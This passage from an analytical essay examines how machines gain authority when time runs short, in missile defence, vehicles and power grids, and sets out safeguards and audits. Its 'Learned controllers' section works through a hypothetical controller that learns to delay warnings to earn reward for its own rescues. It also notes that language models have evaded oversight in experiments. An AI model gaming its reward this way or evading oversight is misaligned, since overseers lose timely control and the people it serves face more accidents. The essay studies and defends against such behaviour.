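An organisation can also reduce the number of people, or the space between vehicles, until only a machine can respond in time. The missile-defence industry openly discusses reducing the number of people. At a symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports him saying this could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to two. Major General Francisco Lozano, who runs the US Army's missile and space programmes, wants more AI in fire control to "reduce the manpower footprint", according to GovCon Wire (2025). Launchers now have crews of two or three, and Lozano envisages missiles in containers that need only occasional checks.

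Neither of them presents staff cuts as a way to give machines authority, and Wald's plan keeps people supervising. But the cuts reduce how many threats those people can handle. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, one operator could approve engagements with three fast missiles. If operators could work separately, 12 could handle 36 missiles and two could handle six. An attack by 20 missiles would then require the automatic mode only because of the staff cuts, although the organisation could truthfully say afterwards that people were too slow.

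Aghion and Tirole find that some overload can be good for a company. A boss with too many subordinates cannot interfere much, and subordinates who know this put more effort into finding good projects. A machine that follows fixed rules does not try harder when it is supervised less, so overloading its supervisors reduces their control, and the only benefit is lower wage costs.

Shortening the distance between vehicles also creates time pressure. In truck platooning, computers let trucks follow one another closely to save fuel. At 80 km/h, a truck covers a 10 m gap in 0.45 s, but the model driver in the UN's lane-keeping regulation takes 1.15 s to start braking. A driver therefore cannot be responsible for reacting to the truck ahead, and the machine holds that authority for as long as the gap stays short. This urgency is manufactured, but it involves no deception. Everyone involved can know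 about it and accept it, and the driver can reverse it by dropping back.

### Learned controllers

A controller that follows fixed rules cannot learn that delay is advantageous, although its designers can. A trained controller might learn this if its training rewards outcomes reached under its own control.

Suppose training gives a controller 1 point for each hazard it resolves itself and deducts 10 points for each accident. If the controller warns a person 40 s before harm, the person resolves 90 per cent of hazards. The controller takes over the rest at 10 s and fails in 3 per cent of them. If it gives no warning, it takes over every hazard at 10 s and fails at the same rate.

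| Behaviour | Accidents per 1,000 hazards | Average score if only its own rescues count | Average score if every rescue counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at 40 s | 3 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Stay silent until 10 s | 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first scoring rule favours silence by almost ten to one, even though silence causes ten times as many accidents. If the score counts every rescue, whoever makes it, warning early earns the higher score. The penalty for accidents is the same under both rules, so a heavy penalty does not by itself prevent the problem.

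A controller can learn to warn late without wanting authority. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so late warnings can emerge as a side effect even in a system with no representation of who is in charge. Intent would require the system to take account of the handover rule and delay because control serves some further goal. One test is to move the threshold from 10 to 20 s without retraining. A habit left over from training should keep producing warnings at the old time, while warnings that shift to just before the new threshold would suggest that the system is responding to the rule. Such a shift would not prove intent, because a controller that receives the threshold as an input could have learned the shift as another habit.

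Some language models have evaded oversight in experiments, but that does not establish that any controller in service delays its warnings. The closest example so far is Balachandran and Atkins's take-off model, which does not learn from experience but returned control to the pilot too early when automatic control carried a high penalty. Returning control early is the opposite of delaying a warning, but it had the same cause, a score that depended on who was in control.

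### The argument from an adversary's speed

Governments often say that the time pressure comes from outside and leaves them no choice. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, made a strong version of this argument about Golden Dome in August 2025, at an event held by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence. In the group's transcript, *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), Porter says that the timelines rule out a person in or on the loop, and that only "fully autonomous command and control" will do. This goes further than General Guetlein's plan, which keeps people in the loop in peacetime.

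Porter's most specific figure is for a single interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile. Less than about 7 s pass between the interceptor's last update on the target's position and the moment its own sensor finds the target. That is too short for a person to steer the interceptor at the end of its flight, but it doesn't rule out a person approving the launch, which comes earlier, or choosing the engagement mode, which comes earlier still.

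Porter's point about communications is harder to answer. A large attack would come from many places at once, and the enemy would probably jam radio links, so no command centre could rely on having complete information. The system cannot get approval from a person it cannot reach, however much time there is. But Porter also expects noisy data, false signals and many decoys. Automatic firing makes the most mistakes in those conditions, and under Porter's design nobody could notice the mistakes.

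The other difficulty is that adversaries respond. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. The rival can reason the same way. If both sides automate, neither gains a lasting lead, and both lose the time they had for checking.

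Altmann and Sauer think the loss of time for checking is serious because such time helped keep Cold War false alarms from leading to war. Missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours. They imagine two swarms of armed drones close together in a crisis, each programmed to react within a split second. A glint of sunlight or a malfunction could start a fight that neither government had chosen. They compare this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading, but rival states have no authority above them that can impose such a pause, as stock exchanges do.

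The reply applies better to some weapons than to others. Automated attack forces directly shorten the other side's time to respond. A purely defensive system does so only indirectly, for instance if the other side builds faster missiles to defeat it, because automating an interceptor does not make the incoming missile fly faster. The distinction is less clear in orbit, where sensors and interceptors can serve defence or a first strike, as *Decisions without deciders* in The Space Review points out. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to adversaries who both have such weapons.

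Automation can also give people more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes both possibilities for nuclear forces. Fear of losing a fast war could push governments to launch on warning, before an attack lands, or to authorize commanders in advance to fire. Faster detection could instead give leaders longer to think. The essay finds no empirical evidence yet to settle the question, but predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

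Much depends on whether the people approving interceptions get the time that automation saves. In the earlier Golden Dome example, if software cut detection and tracking from 45 s to 25 s, the decision window would grow from 35 s to 55 s, and the same teams could approve 110 interceptions instead of 70. That is still far short of 300, so Porter's argument holds for the largest attacks. It fails for an attack by 100 missiles, unless the organisation has used the extra 20 s for something else or dismissed some of the teams.

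### Who may declare an emergency

Emergency powers in constitutions raise a similar, much older problem. Declaring a state of emergency usually shifts power from parliament and the courts to the government, so a government that can declare one by itself decides whether it gets more power. The Roman Republic separated the decision to grant emergency powers from their use. A consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator, who was normally someone else and whose powers expired after six months.

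Modern constitutions separate them less consistently. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 per cent of countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions. In 2017, 81 per cent of those let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 per cent in 1950. But 56 per cent required someone else to approve the declaration, up from 44 per cent. Some leaders have used an emergency to dissolve the parliament that was overseeing them, and 15 per cent of emergency provisions now forbid this. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that parliament should need a larger majority each time it extends an emergency, so that a shrinking minority can end it.

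*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) scores each constitution on how easy it is to declare an emergency and on how much power the government gains by doing so. These scores correspond to the cost and the value of taking control in the delay model. The paper found that governments tend to declare more emergencies where doing so is easier. It stresses that natural disasters need to be treated separately from political turmoil, since a government can do much more to provoke or exaggerate turmoil than an earthquake.

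Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and under autocratic governments. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, they were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one, which is surprising because a longer list makes it easier to act lawfully.

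In *Covid and the Constitution*, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that during the pandemic unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. More permissive emergency provisions again went with more unlawful behaviour. Because the countries compared differ in many other ways, these findings cannot prove that permissive rules cause abuse, but they do count against the idea that a government with generous emergency powers will have no need to exceed them.

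A machine that gains authority when its own estimate of the remaining time runs low is like a head of state who can declare an emergency without anyone's approval. Trains partly avoid this, because the signalling system sets the stopping point and the onboard computer works out only when to brake for it. In many cars, by contrast, one system detects the obstacle, estimates the time to collision and applies the brakes. A parliament can meet within days to approve or end an emergency, but nobody can get a second opinion in the last 10 s before a crash, so any separation between estimating the time and acting on the estimate has to be in place beforehand.

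## Safeguards for authority that depends on time

A machine that gains authority when time runs short should not be the only source of the estimate of how much time is left. A second estimate, from different sensors and software, guards against faults and some kinds of deception, and makes it harder for the machine or its maker to benefit from a short estimate.

How much a second clock helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose each clock detects 95 per cent of real emergencies, raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe situations, and errs independently of the others.

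| Rule for giving the machine authority | Real emergencies caught | False emergencies per million safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One clock | 95% | 1,000 |
| Either of two clocks | 99.8% | 2,000 |
| Both of two clocks | 90% | 1 |
| Any two of three clocks | 99.3% | 3 |

Stopping a train needlessly does little harm, so either clock should be able to stop it. An interceptor should launch only when both clocks agree, which is roughly the rule Petrov applied in 1983 when ground radars had not confirmed the satellite warning. The two-of-three rule protects well against both needless action and failure to act, but it requires a third set of equipment.

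These figures assume that the clocks share no weakness. If one false emergency in ten comes from a cause that affects every clock, the last two rules each let through about 100 per million. Clocks that run copies of the same program share its faults. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants to support using different designs as the established defence against shared faults.

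*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to self-driving cars. A learned model drives, while a simpler detector based on laser scans looks for obstacles the model has missed and can stop the car. Safety standards normally forbid such a detector from using the learned model's outputs, because one error could then defeat both. Bansal and colleagues prove that some sharing is harmless under stated assumptions. For example, the detector may use the learned model's lane markings, because finding lanes does not depend on finding obstacles. The proof covers only faults in software, so a mirror that puts a false obstacle into the laser scan could still stop the car.

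### A cap based on reversibility

An attacker may be able to fake a short time to impact, but nobody can recall an interceptor that has hit its target. Designers can therefore set two limits and apply the stricter one:

machine's authority = the lower of (what the remaining time allows, what the action's reversibility allows)

Under this rule, a machine may sound a siren, brake lightly or pause insulin because little time is left before harm, but it may never take an irreversible action for that reason alone. This greatly reduces what someone can gain by faking an emergency.

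The cap can also allow real harm. If firing always needed a person's approval, a ship's close-in gun would be useless against a missile 2 s away. A workable cap lets the machine act when time is short and another condition is met, such as a matching reading from a second clock, a target outside the friendly corridor, or a commander's prior approval for one area and one hour. Implanted defibrillators already meet such a condition. A shock is irreversible, but the device has measured a dangerous rhythm for a set period, and a doctor has chosen the settings for that patient.

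Designers should classify an action as reversible or irreversible by the worst likely result of a false activation, not by whether the machine can send the opposite command. A car that brakes by mistake can release its brakes, but that does not undo a collision from behind. Inagaki reproduces advice on air traffic control that leads to a similar division. It recommends high automation for gathering and analysing information where the automation is reliable, and lower automation for high-risk decisions.

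### Run-time assurance

Designers can also restrict a machine's emergency authority to a few thoroughly tested actions. Run-time assurance does this for controllers too complex to verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the best-known version, Simplex. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee does the normal work, a simple controller handles dangerous situations, and a monitor switches control between them.

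In run-time assurance, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge until the last moment when the simple one could still bring the system back to safety, then switches. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with a pilot in place of the complex controller. According to *GURU*, engineers have applied run-time assurance to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a safety monitor on a wheeled robot. A controller trained to imitate examples steered the robot along a path. The monitor kept the robot safe when the researchers introduced faults, and each check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

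The main drawback is that the monitor can switch controllers too early. Engineers can usually prove recovery from only some of the states where it is possible, so the monitor takes over when the complex controller could have safely continued. Jäger and colleagues reduce early switching by offering several backup controllers and calculating the safe region for current conditions. They also review two alternatives. A filter that corrects each unsafe command can switch on and off repeatedly near the boundary and wear out the machinery. Gradually blending two controllers avoids jerks, but their commands can cancel each other out.

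A backup with only one response can also be crude. In the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues improve on, the safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop. Their safety layer first returns an unsafe proposal to the learned model, along with the limit it broke, so that the model can propose something else. It overrides the model if the new proposal is also unsafe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such monitors because nobody can yet fully verify realistic learned systems. But a monitor that receives false data will respond to the wrong danger. Monitors also need a safe backup action, which missile defence often lacks.

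### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

If a machine takes control when the estimated time to harm falls to 3 s and returns it as soon as the estimate rises above 3 s, small errors in the estimate can make control switch back and forth repeatedly. The usual remedy is to set a higher threshold for returning control than for taking it. The machine might take over at 3 s but return control only after the estimate has stayed at or above 6 s for 5 s.

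The evidence that rapid switching harms people's performance is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) gave six pilots a tracking task along with fuel tanks to manage and gauges to watch. The tracking task alternated between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 s. Pilots tracked most accurately with 15 s cycles, and significantly better than with 60 s cycles. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that very short cycles disrupt performance, and Inagaki repeats this conclusion.

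Pilots reported more mental effort and time pressure with the short cycles, although neither difference reached statistical significance (p = 0.08 and 0.06). Cycle length made no difference to their accuracy in the first 15 s after they resumed tracking, so errors apparently built up later in the longer manual periods. Two other experiments that Inagaki reviews also showed no clear harm. One found both benefits and drawbacks from short cycles, and the other found no deficits and faster reactions on one task.

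In the 1995 experiment, control switched on a fixed schedule and nobody faced an emergency, so it provides little evidence about a driver who gets control back unexpectedly in traffic. Scallen and colleagues propose a minimum time between transfers of a task in either direction. A safety system should apply this minimum only to returning control, because having to wait before taking control again could prevent a second rescue.

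A gap between thresholds keeps the machine in charge for longer than necessary. It also lets an attacker who can hold the estimate at 5 s prevent control from ever returning to the person.

### Emergency authority that expires

Under a time limit, the machine's wider authority lapses after a set period unless a person renews it, much as a Roman dictator's powers lapsed after six months. Some insulin pumps already work this way, resuming insulin delivery within two hours of automatically suspending it.

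Expiry matters most for engagement modes, because people can forget to change them back. If a ship switches to automatic for a ten-minute attack and stays there for three days, any airliner that passes in that time faces a risk from a mode that was useful only during the attack.

Renewal takes attention, possibly in the middle of an attack, so the system should request it early. The system should also never stop a manoeuvre halfway, because a pull-up that ends at the time limit could be worse than none. If people have to renew often, they start doing it out of habit. Requiring a second person after the first few renewals would make that less likely.

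A limit can count something other than minutes. In the emergency-landing model of Mballo and colleagues, an aircraft may leave its normal operating range only while:

sum over time of (cost per second of the current violation) ≤ fixed budget

With a budget of 30 units, the aircraft could spend 30 s under a mild overload that uses 1 unit per second, or 10 s under a heavier one that uses 3. The designer can raise these rates if the aircraft's parts are near the end of their fatigue life. An air-defence system could use the same idea by letting the automatic mode fire, for example, four interceptors before a person has to renew its authority.

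### Buying time

Delegating authority is unnecessary if people have enough time. For a car that can see an obstacle at distance d, the decision window is:

window = d/v − v/2a

In the first braking example, with 60 m of visibility at 20 m/s, the window was 1.75 s. Slowing to 15 m/s extends it to 3.1 s but adds 17 s to each kilometre. Sensors with a range of 80 m extend it to 2.75 s without slowing the car.

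Bansal and colleagues use this relation to set a maximum safe speed. Their laser-based detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle only if:

obstacle height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the software. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, which are invented values, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away. A car that needs 0.5 s to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from 78 km/h. To guarantee a stop for an obstacle 0.3 m high, the car must stay below 52 km/h.

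Earlier detection and several layers of defence can give people more time to respond to a missile. In the earlier ship example, a missile at 750 m/s left a window of 17 s because it appeared only 25 km away. If an aircraft detects it at 100 km, the window grows to 117 s. People can then approve long-range shots, and only the last layer has to be automatic. This requires an aircraft, its crew and a data link that an enemy may jam.

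Stock exchanges can gain time by halting trading. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, halt it again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. A halt also prevents legitimate trades, and some investors may sell faster as the index nears a threshold.

Inagaki notes that a high level of automation can itself give an operator more time, for example when a machine takes over routine tasks so that the operator can concentrate on the important one. The operator may then know less about what the machine has been doing.

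### Rules written and rehearsed beforehand

Rules written in advance let people exercise judgement before the emergency. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend Israeli missile warnings, which rely on such rules, as a model. A complete rule specifies what triggers an action, which targets or places are off limits, who may change the rule and when it lapses.

The Space Review adds that somebody must have the power to order and override the machine's decisions in an emergency, and must answer for them, with the legal basis settled beforehand. American telecommunications already has a similar arrangement, with binding rules that give some users priority in a crisis.

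Rehearsals show how far to trust a rule. If it works in n realistic trials without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below:

3/n (at 95 per cent confidence)

Three hundred trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1 per cent. These limits apply only if the trials resemble real events. Patriot's rules suited a heavy missile attack, which never came in 2003. Exercises should therefore include false tracks, broken radio links and situations the rule's designers did not foresee.

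### Auditing warning times

Someone inside a system may gain authority by warning late, so investigators need to know when a warning was first possible. For each hazard, the log should record when it was first detectable, when people were warned and when authority passed. For the Tempe crash, the log would show a 5.4 s delay between detection and warning.

The controller's own log is not enough to determine when a hazard became detectable, so an auditor should replay the raw sensor data through separate software. The replay should include harmless situations so that hindsight does not make every hazard look obvious.

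Suppose a controller takes over 10 seconds before the last moment when intervening would still work. An auditor sorts the controller's warnings by how much time was left when people received them.

| Time left when people were told | Hazards | Detectable at least 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 s | 21 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 s | 18 | 8 |
| **8 to 10 s** | **42** | **31** |
| 6 to 8 s | 20 | 8 |
| 4 to 6 s | 19 | 7 |

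If the 10 s threshold had no effect on when warnings came, a warning close to it would be about equally likely to fall on either side. Of the 60 warnings between 8 and 12 s, 42 came just after the machine had taken over. A split at least that lopsided in this direction would happen by chance only about once in 750 times. The replay strengthens the suspicion, because almost all of the extra 22 or so warnings were about hazards that people could have been told about much sooner.

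The pattern does not prove a motive, so the auditor should next check whether waiting made the warnings more accurate. A controller could also avoid the cluster by warning at 13 s, which leaves people 3 s to respond, so the audit should compare the notice people got with the time they need. Systems that rarely meet a hazard will produce too few cases for this test, and their auditors will have to rely on near misses and simulations.

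An article in The Space Review lists three more things to record for each decision: what the system observed and how confident it was, the options it considered and their scores, and the model version. It warns against asking a second model to explain a decision afterwards, because the explanation may be plausible without being true. An audit mainly requires storage and staff to replay the data. It makes delay more likely to be discovered, which can remove the advantage of delaying.

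### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of these safeguards for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
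- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The article sets no minimum time for any of this, and the American Directive 3000.09 sets none for a veto. A stop button that an operator has only 3 s to press might or might not count as effective oversight. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) points out that the law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. Awareness of the bias would do little to help an operator who has no time to check the system's output.

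As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July, although The Space Review reported that they took full effect on 2 August. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

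Few of the systems that hand authority to a machine in an emergency will come directly under the article. The main exception is medical devices that use machine learning. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, and only a few of its provisions cover products such as aircraft, trains, cars and machinery. New aviation rules must take the oversight requirements into account, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements for machinery by August 2028. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which probably excludes most controllers with fixed rules.

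### Testing a hypothetical system

Suppose a company offers a learned controller for a regional electricity grid. The controller warns operators ten minutes before a possible collapse. With 30 seconds left, it disconnects districts unless someone objects, and with less than 10 seconds left, it acts without human input.

| Safeguard | What the company proposes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clock | The controller estimates the time itself | Fails. Add relays that measure the grid's frequency separately |
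| Reversibility cap | Staff can reconnect a district within 20 minutes | Passes for homes. Exclude hospitals |
| Run-time assurance | The controller may operate any switch | Fails. Allow 12 tested disconnections |
| Switching rules | It takes and returns control at 10 s | Fails. Return control at 60 s |
| Expiry | None | Fails. Require renewal after 15 minutes |
| Buying time | The grid keeps some spare generation running | Passes in part. More would cost money every day |
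| Rules and rehearsal | Written rules and 30 simulated emergencies | Passes in part. Thirty clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 10% |
| Warning-time audit | The log records warnings only | Fails. Store the raw sensor data |
| Article 14 | Operators have a stop button | Unclear. A 20 s veto window may be too short to check a whole grid |

The company should first fix the clock and the list of permitted switches, because a single faulty estimate could otherwise allow a disconnection that nobody has tested. Until then, operators could use the controller for its ten-minute warnings and leave the last seconds to conventional relays, which already disconnect customers automatically when a grid's frequency falls too far.
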